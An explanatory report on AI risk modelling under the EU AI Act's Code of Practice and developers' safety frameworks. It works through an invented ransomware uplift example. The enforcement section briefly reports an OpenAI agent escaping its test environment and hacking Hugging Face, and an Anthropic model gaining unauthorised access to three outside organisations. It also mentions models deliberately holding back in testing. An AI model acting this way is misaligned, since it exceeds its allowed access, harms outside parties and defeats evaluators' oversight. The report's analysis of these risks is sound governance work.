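# Regulatory demand for AI risk models: the EU Code of Practice, developer safety frameworks and research priorities

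## What a risk model is, with a worked example

A risk model is a structured account of how a source of danger could lead to harm, usually including how likely and how severe the harm would be. Nuclear and aviation engineers, banks and insurers have used risk models for decades. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence, where much of the demand for it comes from rules. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, commit to modeling the large-scale risks of their most capable systems. Several developers have made related promises in their own safety frameworks, and some US states, including California, have passed laws that call for risk assessments.

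The word "model" has two meanings in this field. An AI model is the trained system under assessment, such as the one behind a chatbot. A risk model is an analysis of the harm that system could cause, and it may be a spreadsheet, a diagram or a few pages of prose.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Code names four areas of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Each area is too broad to analyse as a whole, so analysts work with risk scenarios, which are concrete ways the harm could happen. For example, a criminal gang might use an AI model to help it break into a hospital's network and lock the files. A risk estimate gives the probability and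 severity of that harm, in numbers or in words.

Uplift is how much an AI model increases an attacker's success, reach or speed over what was possible without it. An acceptance criterion is the rule a developer or regulator uses to decide whether an estimated risk is acceptable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of US aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

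In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat scenario building and risk estimation as two parts of risk modelling that belong together. Scenario building traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assigns them a likelihood and a severity. The estimates need not be precise figures. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places pandemics, cyber attacks and other threats on one grid of likelihood and impact bands. Murray and Touzet are both at SaferAI, an organisation that argues for using numbers wherever they are feasible. One of its reasons is that nobody can disprove a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cyber crime, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage would clearly be wrong if the damage stayed flat.

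### Capability evaluations and safety cases

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do. For example, testers might find that it solves 22 out of 40 hacking exercises. Touzet and colleagues say that a capability score is an input to a risk model and never its output. The score does not measure harm, which also depends on who would use the ability, against whom, and what defences they would meet.

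A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It starts from that conclusion and works down through the claims that support it, whereas a risk model follows the order of events, from the attacker's first move to the victim's loss. If a developer claims in a safety case to have found and estimated all the main hazards, a risk model could provide the support needed for that claim. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it is not meant to cover all the scenarios or estimate their likelihood. The distinction is less clear in practice. Murray and colleagues cite several attempts to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case, and one that combines evidence about threats and safeguards into an overall estimate of risk.

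### An invented example

Suppose that a developer wants to know how much damage its new AI model could add to ransomware, the crime of locking a firm's data and demanding payment. All the figures in this example are invented. The risk model has four inputs, and their product is the expected loss per year:

expected loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

| Input | Without the AI model | With the AI model | Where a real study would get it |
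|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 260 | Baseline from police and security-industry counts plus assumptions; increase from expert judgement |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 2.5 | Mostly judgement in both columns |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | Baseline from incident reports and judgement; increase from judgement informed by test scores |
| Loss per successful attack | EUR 4 million | EUR 4 million | Insurance and incident data; judgement that AI leaves it unchanged |
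| Expected loss per year | EUR 80 million | EUR 182 million | Arithmetic |

Without the AI model, 200 groups make 400 attempts a year, and the 20 that succeed cost EUR 80 million. With it, 260 groups make 650 attempts a year, and the 45.5 that succeed on average cost EUR 182 million. The uplift is EUR 102 million a year.

No input rose by more than 40%, but the total more than doubled because the increases multiply (1.3 × 1.25 × 1.4 is about 2.3). A tester who looked only at how well the AI model helps with a break-in would have found the 40% increase and missed the other two.

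The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. If a group has a 25% chance of getting into the network, then a 40% chance of spreading through it, then a 50% chance of doing enough damage to extort the victim, its overall chance of success is 5%. If the AI model helps only with getting in, and raises that chance to 35%, the overall chance rises to 7%. A defender can also use this calculation to decide where to spend money. In this scenario, security measures that brought the chance of getting in back down to 25% would cancel the AI model's contribution to the success rate.

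### Where the numbers come from

The first of the six steps in Murray and colleagues' method is to choose the scenarios. They sort cyber attacks by actor, target and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations, and keep those that are plausible, have happened often, or could benefit most from AI. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), selects nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the selection leans towards crimes that already exist, but argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total over twelve months.

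Next they break each scenario into steps. For the cyber scenarios they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, and keep a tactic only if its failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one has, so the chances can be multiplied. In the scenario of ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, the eight steps from first entry to the removal of stolen data have most likely values between 50% and 90%, and the product is only about 8%. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but experts may each picture a different route through them, and the combined figure may then describe no attack that any of them had in mind.

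The third step sets the baseline, which is the risk without AI. Only parts of it rest on data. To count the groups in the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues start from a report that LockBit, a large ransomware service, had 193 affiliates at its peak. They assume 150 affiliates for each of three leading services and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. They then assume that these affiliates form 200 skilled groups of about ten people and that 40% of the groups pursue firms of the right size. Published surveys suggest that 40% of attackers use a second method of extortion and that 29% of break-ins exploit a software flaw. Applying these percentages leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

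The number of attempts per group was no easier to estimate. A calculation from working hours gave 150 a year, one from reported successes gave 350, and a guess at how often a group must get paid to keep its morale up gave 400. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. They did not use a worldwide count of 493 million ransomware attempts in a year, which would have meant about 160,000 per criminal, because they suspected that such counts include every phishing email or network scan.

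An outside specialist reviews each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. They had cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, and he replied that this step would hardly slow an attacker down. He thought the chance of running malicious code, which they had raised from 50% to 85%, was "probably a little high" and proposed 60%. So the review can catch large errors, at least with this reviewer, but it is little help in deciding whether 50% or 60% is right. The original entries for all three steps included a warning that the source material was weak.

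### From test scores to uplift

The fourth step is to find measurements of the AI model that could indicate how much it helps. Controlled trials of people working with and without AI would be the best evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly, so Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) instead. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures the ability to deceive a victim by email, although some of the scenarios depend on that ability.

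In the fifth step, which matters most to the result, experts judge how the test score relates to the probability of the crime. They suppose that a particular test task is the hardest one the AI model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that AI model would be to get into the network. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. The experts repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which produces a curve from test score to probability. A developer with a new AI model can then read a probability off the curve without convening the experts again.

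Collecting estimates from experts is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part, and each had to supply 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, prompted to play five different specialists. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together in the risk model, and the two groups' estimates of total uplift sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. No record of real attacks is good enough to show which group was closer. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and this evidence supports their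 advice.

### What a range does to the result

The sixth step combines the estimates and their ranges. In the invented example, the experts' best guess for the chance of getting into the network with the AI model's help might be 35%, with a plausible range of 20% to 60%. The chance of a successful attack would then lie between 4% and 12%. With every other input fixed, the expected loss would range from EUR 104 million to EUR 312 million. The uplift would range from EUR 24 million to EUR 232 million, an almost tenfold spread caused by uncertainty about one step of one input.

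An acceptance criterion must state which figure it applies to, such as the average or the probability of exceeding some amount. If the developer's rule were that an AI model may add no more than EUR 150 million a year, the central estimate would be within the limit but the upper end of the range would exceed it.

When several inputs have ranges, it would be misleading to multiply all the lowest values and all the highest ones, since they will seldom occur together. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a value for each input from a probability distribution fitted to the experts' answers, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The totals form a distribution of their own, from which one can read an average or the chance of a loss above a given size. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1. For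 quantities they use a relative of the beta distribution known as PERT, with a lower bound *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper bound *b*, whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Under this formula, the expected loss can change even when nobody changes their best guess. Suppose the most likely loss per attack is still EUR 4 million, but the loss could be as low as EUR 2 million or as high as EUR 12 million. The mean is then EUR 5 million, and the expected loss with the AI model rises from EUR 182 million to EUR 227.5 million, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. A narrower, more even range would lower the mean again.

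A similar effect influenced the cyber study. Seven of its nine scenarios showed more risk with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, showed less. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decrease to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest is an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

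The simulation also omits whatever the risk model leaves out. If more gangs join in when attacks become easier, the number of groups and the chance of success will rise together, and very large totals will be more common than in a simulation that draws the two independently. Murray and colleagues do not measure that link. Their ranges reflect uncertainty about average values, so the ranges probably understate the risk where a few enormous attacks cause much of the damage. If an AI model performs below its real ability in testing, because the testers did too little to elicit it or because the AI model deliberately held back, every estimate that depends on the test scores will be too low.

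*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, although the Code requires it. Companies still have to produce risk models. Is that requirement a reason to prioritise risk modelling more highly in AI safety research than its scientific merit alone would justify?

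## What the EU Code of Practice requires of risk models

The EU's demand for risk models comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 under Article 56 of the AI Act. The Code offers one way for providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, to meet their duties under the Act, which the EU agreed in 2024. Article 55 requires providers whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not mention risk modelling.

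The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety and Security chapter after the Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting.

Signing the Code is optional. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its obligations under the Act. A provider can also show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The main benefit of signing is lighter treatment by the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. In an August 2025 notice, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission promised signatories a smaller burden and more legal certainty. Non-signatories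 may face more requests for information and for access to their AI models, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

### Who has signed, and how many providers the chapter covers

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 if its models pose systemic risk, and must explain to the AI Office how else it assesses them.

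The chapter covers very few companies. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. That number could grow, because the Act presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of total computation. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of AI models would pass this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or to let providers contest the presumption quickly. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke of about ten companies with the most advanced AI models.

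### One AI model, from identification to launch

Suppose the developer in the invented ransomware example has signed the Code and wants to sell its new AI model in the EU. It first needs a Framework, the standing document that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk. It must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before launch, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework contains the developer's acceptance criteria, the safeguards it would add as its models become more dangerous, and a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far.

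The developer then identifies the systemic risks (Measure 2.1). It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and keeps those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Regardless of what it finds, it must also include the Code's four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

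The descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks refer to lower barriers for malicious actors and to greater impact. These effects are forms of uplift, so the developer needs a baseline without the AI model to compare against.

Next, the developer writes risk scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). The ransomware gang could be one scenario for cyber offence. The developer also gathers background information, for example from incident databases, forecasts and expert panels, and runs capability evaluations. Murray and colleagues used roughly these materials for their baseline and test scores.

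The next step is risk modelling (Measure 3.3), which Samwald and colleagues define as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a systemic risk might materialise. The developer must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, build on its scenarios, and consider the information it has gathered. In a separate estimation step (Measure 3.4), the developer states the probability and severity of the harm. Touzet and colleagues would call both steps risk modelling. In the ransomware example, Measure 3.3 covers the chain from break-in to extortion, and Measure 3.4 covers the figure of EUR 102 million a year.

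The developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). For the four specified risks, it must use risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. At least one tier must be higher than the new model has reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might be the ability to break into a small firm's test network without human help, and a higher tier the ability to do the same to a well-defended hospital's network. For other risks, the developer may use another kind of acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

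The developer must also add a safety margin in case the AI model improves after the tests, the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or attackers get around the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues also say the margin should reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The developer applies its criteria to each risk separately and to the overall systemic risk.

If the risk is acceptable, the developer may proceed (Measure 4.2). If it is not, or if the developer can foresee that it will soon become unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting, withholding or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it.

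A developer must give the AI Office a Model Report, its account of the AI model and its risks, by the time the model launches. The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer submits an interim version without delay. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2). It must also contain the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out (Measure 7.3). The developer normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public receives at most a summary, and only where publication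 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Fixed duties and open choices

Much of this process is a set of duties with the details left to the signatory.

| Step | Fixed | Left to the signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (2.2) | Some for every identified risk | How many, and how detailed, within what is "appropriate" |
| Risk modelling (3.3) | At least state-of-the-art methods | Which method |
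| Estimation (3.4) | Both probability and severity | Numbers, bands or words |
| Risk tiers (4.1) | Measurable, and based on capability | Where each tier lies, and whether risk estimates form part of its definition |
| Safety margin (4.1) | Must reflect uncertainty and possible change | Its size |
| Decision (4.2) | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The judgement that it is |

The choice of risk modelling method is especially open because the text of Measure 3.3 is so short. Capability evaluations have a detailed appendix. They must be valid, both within the test setting and as a guide to behaviour outside it, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. The appendix also lists suitable qualifications for the testing team, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Risk modelling has no equivalent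 appendix, and the glossary's definition of "high scientific and technical rigour" applies only to evaluations.

The quality the Code requires of a risk model depends largely on the term "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues distinguish from best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers accept among themselves as the best at a given time. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". On a plain reading, a signatory cannot defend a weak risk model by pointing out that its competitors' models are just as weak. Work by academics or non-profit organisations also counts towards the forefront, so outsiders could raise the standard. That possibility also affects developers' incentives to share or withhold better methods.

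It is hard to say where the forefront lies because experts disagree, as Jackson and colleagues found. The method of Murray and colleagues is one candidate, but its totals varied widely, and a signatory could argue that a careful qualitative analysis is more reliable. Measure 3.3 provides no way to settle that dispute.

Two of the Code's recitals, which set out its guiding principles, give signatories more flexibility in choosing methods. A less advanced method is enough if it can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A signatory that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means may also claim to have advanced the state of the art. However, a signatory that relies on a particular method must record why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request. This record may be the AI Office's best evidence of whether the signatory compared methods or picked the most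 convenient one.

Measure 3.4 lets developers express risk estimates in words or numbers. Its examples are a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of euros. The ransomware developer could therefore report an uplift of EUR 102 million a year, with a range from EUR 24 million to EUR 232 million, or it could write "moderate". The estimation method must also be state of the art, so a one-word estimate might one day look inadequate if numerical methods became clearly better. But the AI Office would have trouble insisting on numbers, because the measure expressly permits qualitative estimates.

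### AI models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A signatory can skip some of the work if its AI model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. An AI model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication, or if it went through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report. In either case, the signatory must know the reference well, including its design and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The reference can come from another company if the signatory has enough information about it, including its parameters.

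The new AI model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario.
2. The AI model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference in design, tools, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

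Under the exemption, the signatory does not have to have independent external evaluators test the AI model or give such evaluators free access after launch. If the AI model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. It does not have to publish a summary of the report either. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

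The text does not expressly remove the duties to model and estimate risk. However, a signatory need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so it can probably reuse most of the risk model made for the reference AI model. That seems reasonable for a smaller version of an AI model that has already been through the process. The absence of external testers is harder to defend when the reference AI model qualified by its release date, because it may never have been assessed under the Code.

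The benchmark condition can also miss increases in risk that come from lower running costs. In the ransomware example, more groups attacked and each group attacked more often. If a new AI model matched the old one on every test but cost a tenth as much to run, the number of groups and the frequency of their attacks could both rise. The third condition would cover this case, but only if the signatory thought of it, and it would need a risk model that includes the number of attackers to know whether it could safely claim the exemption.

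The newest and most capable AI models should rarely qualify for the exemption, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. It is likely to matter more for cheaper versions and for companies some way behind the leaders.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. AI models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to a legal briefing on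 Mondaq. The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, as recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The first formal requests for information followed within the month. The legal briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August. The earlier date fits the other reports better. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed requests to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which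 began on Monday 24 August.

Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and Virkkunen says these went to about 20 companies. Others went to the roughly ten companies with the most advanced AI models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Mätzler adds that providers of AI models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Those duties include risk assessment, so the AI Office may well have asked about it, but these accounts mention no question about risk models or risk estimates. TVN24 reports that the safety requests came with Commission guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

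In October attention turned to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

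These incidents raised the question of whether the Act applies before an AI model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagrees, saying in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The answer matters for risk models because an assessment completed just before launch comes too late to prevent an accident in testing. Signatories have weaker grounds to object to the Act applying before release, since they have committed to assess risk throughout development and to continue development only if the risk is acceptable.

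The requests are a preliminary step that can lead to investigations, and by early October the Commission was still reviewing the answers. Judging whether a provider's risk model is state of the art takes more expertise than checking that the provider has submitted the document, and the Commission's capacity is limited. The AI Office had about 125 staff at that time, whereas the chairs had called for 200 people to implement the Act, 100 of them in the unit for AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* had also announced the appointment of Professor Abate from the University of Oxford as the office's lead scientific adviser.

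Official guidance could make that judgement easier. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers Commitment 8 of the Code, which concerns who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report interprets the commitment's wording in light of its context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. There appears to be no such report on risk modelling, but the AI Office discusses implementation with signatories in a taskforce. In July 2026 the taskforce considered how information about real-world use could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

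### Document, method and decision

The demand for a document is strong. The AI Office can easily see whether a Model Report has arrived and whether it contains the results of risk modelling, and a provider that ignores a formal request for information, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine. But a developer could meet this demand by filling in a template for its risk models with little analysis, and learn little about the risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a similar template for frameworks, a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) with suggested wording and blank sections to complete. METR meant it as an example and warns that it may not fully satisfy the Code.

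The Code demands a good risk-modelling method in strong terms, but the demand has been weak in practice so far. To fault a provider's method, the AI Office would need to show that a better one was available. To fine the provider on those grounds, it would also have to show a breach of Article 55, because the fines enforce the Act, while the state-of-the-art standard for risk modelling is in the Code. The AI Office could easily win an extreme case, such as a Model Report with no scenarios, but a dispute over whether a developer should have used numerical estimates would be much harder to win. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and supplement it with guidance in the meantime. Either a review or guidance could turn the general standard into specific requirements.

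The Code does less to make decisions depend on the risk estimate than on the rest of the risk model. A signatory may not launch an AI model whose risks it judges unacceptable, and it must take its analysis into account in that judgement, but it can define its risk tiers by capability alone. Suppose the ransomware developer has declared everything below its hospital tier acceptable, and its AI model falls well short of that tier. It could launch the AI model with an estimated uplift of EUR 102 million a year. It could perhaps do so even with an estimate of EUR 1 billion a year, if it could explain why the higher figure did not change its judgement.

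A risk model has the most influence through the justification that Measure 4.1 requires, in which a signatory explains how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. For the hospital tier, the developer has to explain how hacking ability leads to harm, who would use it, and what would stop them. It needs a risk model for this when it sets the tier, possibly long before it builds the AI model in question. The risk estimate for a particular AI model would directly affect its launch only if the developer had also written a limit on estimated risk into the tier, which the Code allows but does not require.

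## What developers' own frameworks and US state laws require, and what developers publish

Developers were using capability thresholds before the EU wrote them into the Code. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. GovAI adds that these frameworks then served as a foundation for the AI Act and AI laws in California and New York.

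METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of the frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. METR defines these thresholds as levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. A developer can apply such a threshold, like the Code's risk tiers, by measuring the ability alone, and the risk model behind the chosen level may remain unstated.

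### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. The sabotage threshold depends on use as well as ability, because it applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets.

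Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons includes many of the elements of a risk model. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The obstacle is a shortage of expertise that only a few hundred specialists have. The baseline is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023, and the harm is at least comparable to COVID-19. In the ransomware example, the equivalents would be the type of gang, the hardest step and the loss per attack. Anthropic does not state how many such teams exist, how often they would try or how likely they would be to succeed, and it can decide whether an AI model has crossed the threshold without those figures.

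Since version 3.0 of its policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must specify the threat models, Anthropic's term for the particular ways an AI model might cause harm. It must also present the test results, describe the safeguards and how well they work, assess the remaining risk for each threat and overall, and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy therefore explicitly requires a risk model, but it does not require a numerical estimate, so a reasoned judgement that a risk is low would be enough. However, the policy's web page describes reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026).

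Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why a developer might need such an analysis. In February 2026 the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not depend on the threshold judgement alone. It published one for Opus 4.6.

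Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is now for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. If AI developers would normally increase effective computing power ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an increase of about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. Even a perfect measurement of the rate of progress would not show how much harm faster progress would cause.

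### The dropped pause pledge

Before version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy AI models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

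Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations involving AI models that cross the research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

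Anthropic presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. The effects on risk modelling are mixed, because Anthropic has to publish more analysis than before but a finding of high risk is less likely to require it to stop.

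The rewrite also gives more weight to marginal risk, the risk a developer's own AI models add given that other companies' AI models exist. Suppose three developers sell equally capable AI models that together raise ransomware losses by EUR 102 million a year. If one developer withdrew, ransomware gangs would switch to the other two developers' models. Each developer could therefore correctly report a marginal risk close to zero, even while the extra losses continued.

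Anthropic has adopted some protection against this. It must also assess absolute risk, and when it relies on a marginal-risk argument because industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its competitors' abilities and safeguards compare with its own. If that argument is a major factor in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Marginal risk is also harder to estimate, because a developer needs to know about other companies' safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its delay commitments apply.

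### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases an AI model at the High level and while it develops one at the Critical level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, but management makes the final decision.

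OpenAI's criteria for choosing these areas involve some risk modelling. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has to roughly judge a risk's probability to decide whether it is plausible, and judge uplift to decide whether it is net new. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

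The framework has had practical consequences without that figure. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its AI model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence and the Hugging Face incident added urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containment. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Preliminary evidence about capability helped prompt these changes, which is a serious argument for simple thresholds. But such evidence does not show how much harm the added safeguards would prevent, or when they would be sufficient.

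In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, but the new document also covers harmful manipulation. A year earlier, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Signatories of the Code must assess manipulation, so regulation probably brought it back into OpenAI's public risk framework. OpenAI also says in the new document that it has structured processes for developing risk scenarios and threat models.

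Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* by frontierrisk. The framework's main triggers are critical capability levels, at which an AI model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Each has a mitigation approach and a recommended security level. Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels in some areas.

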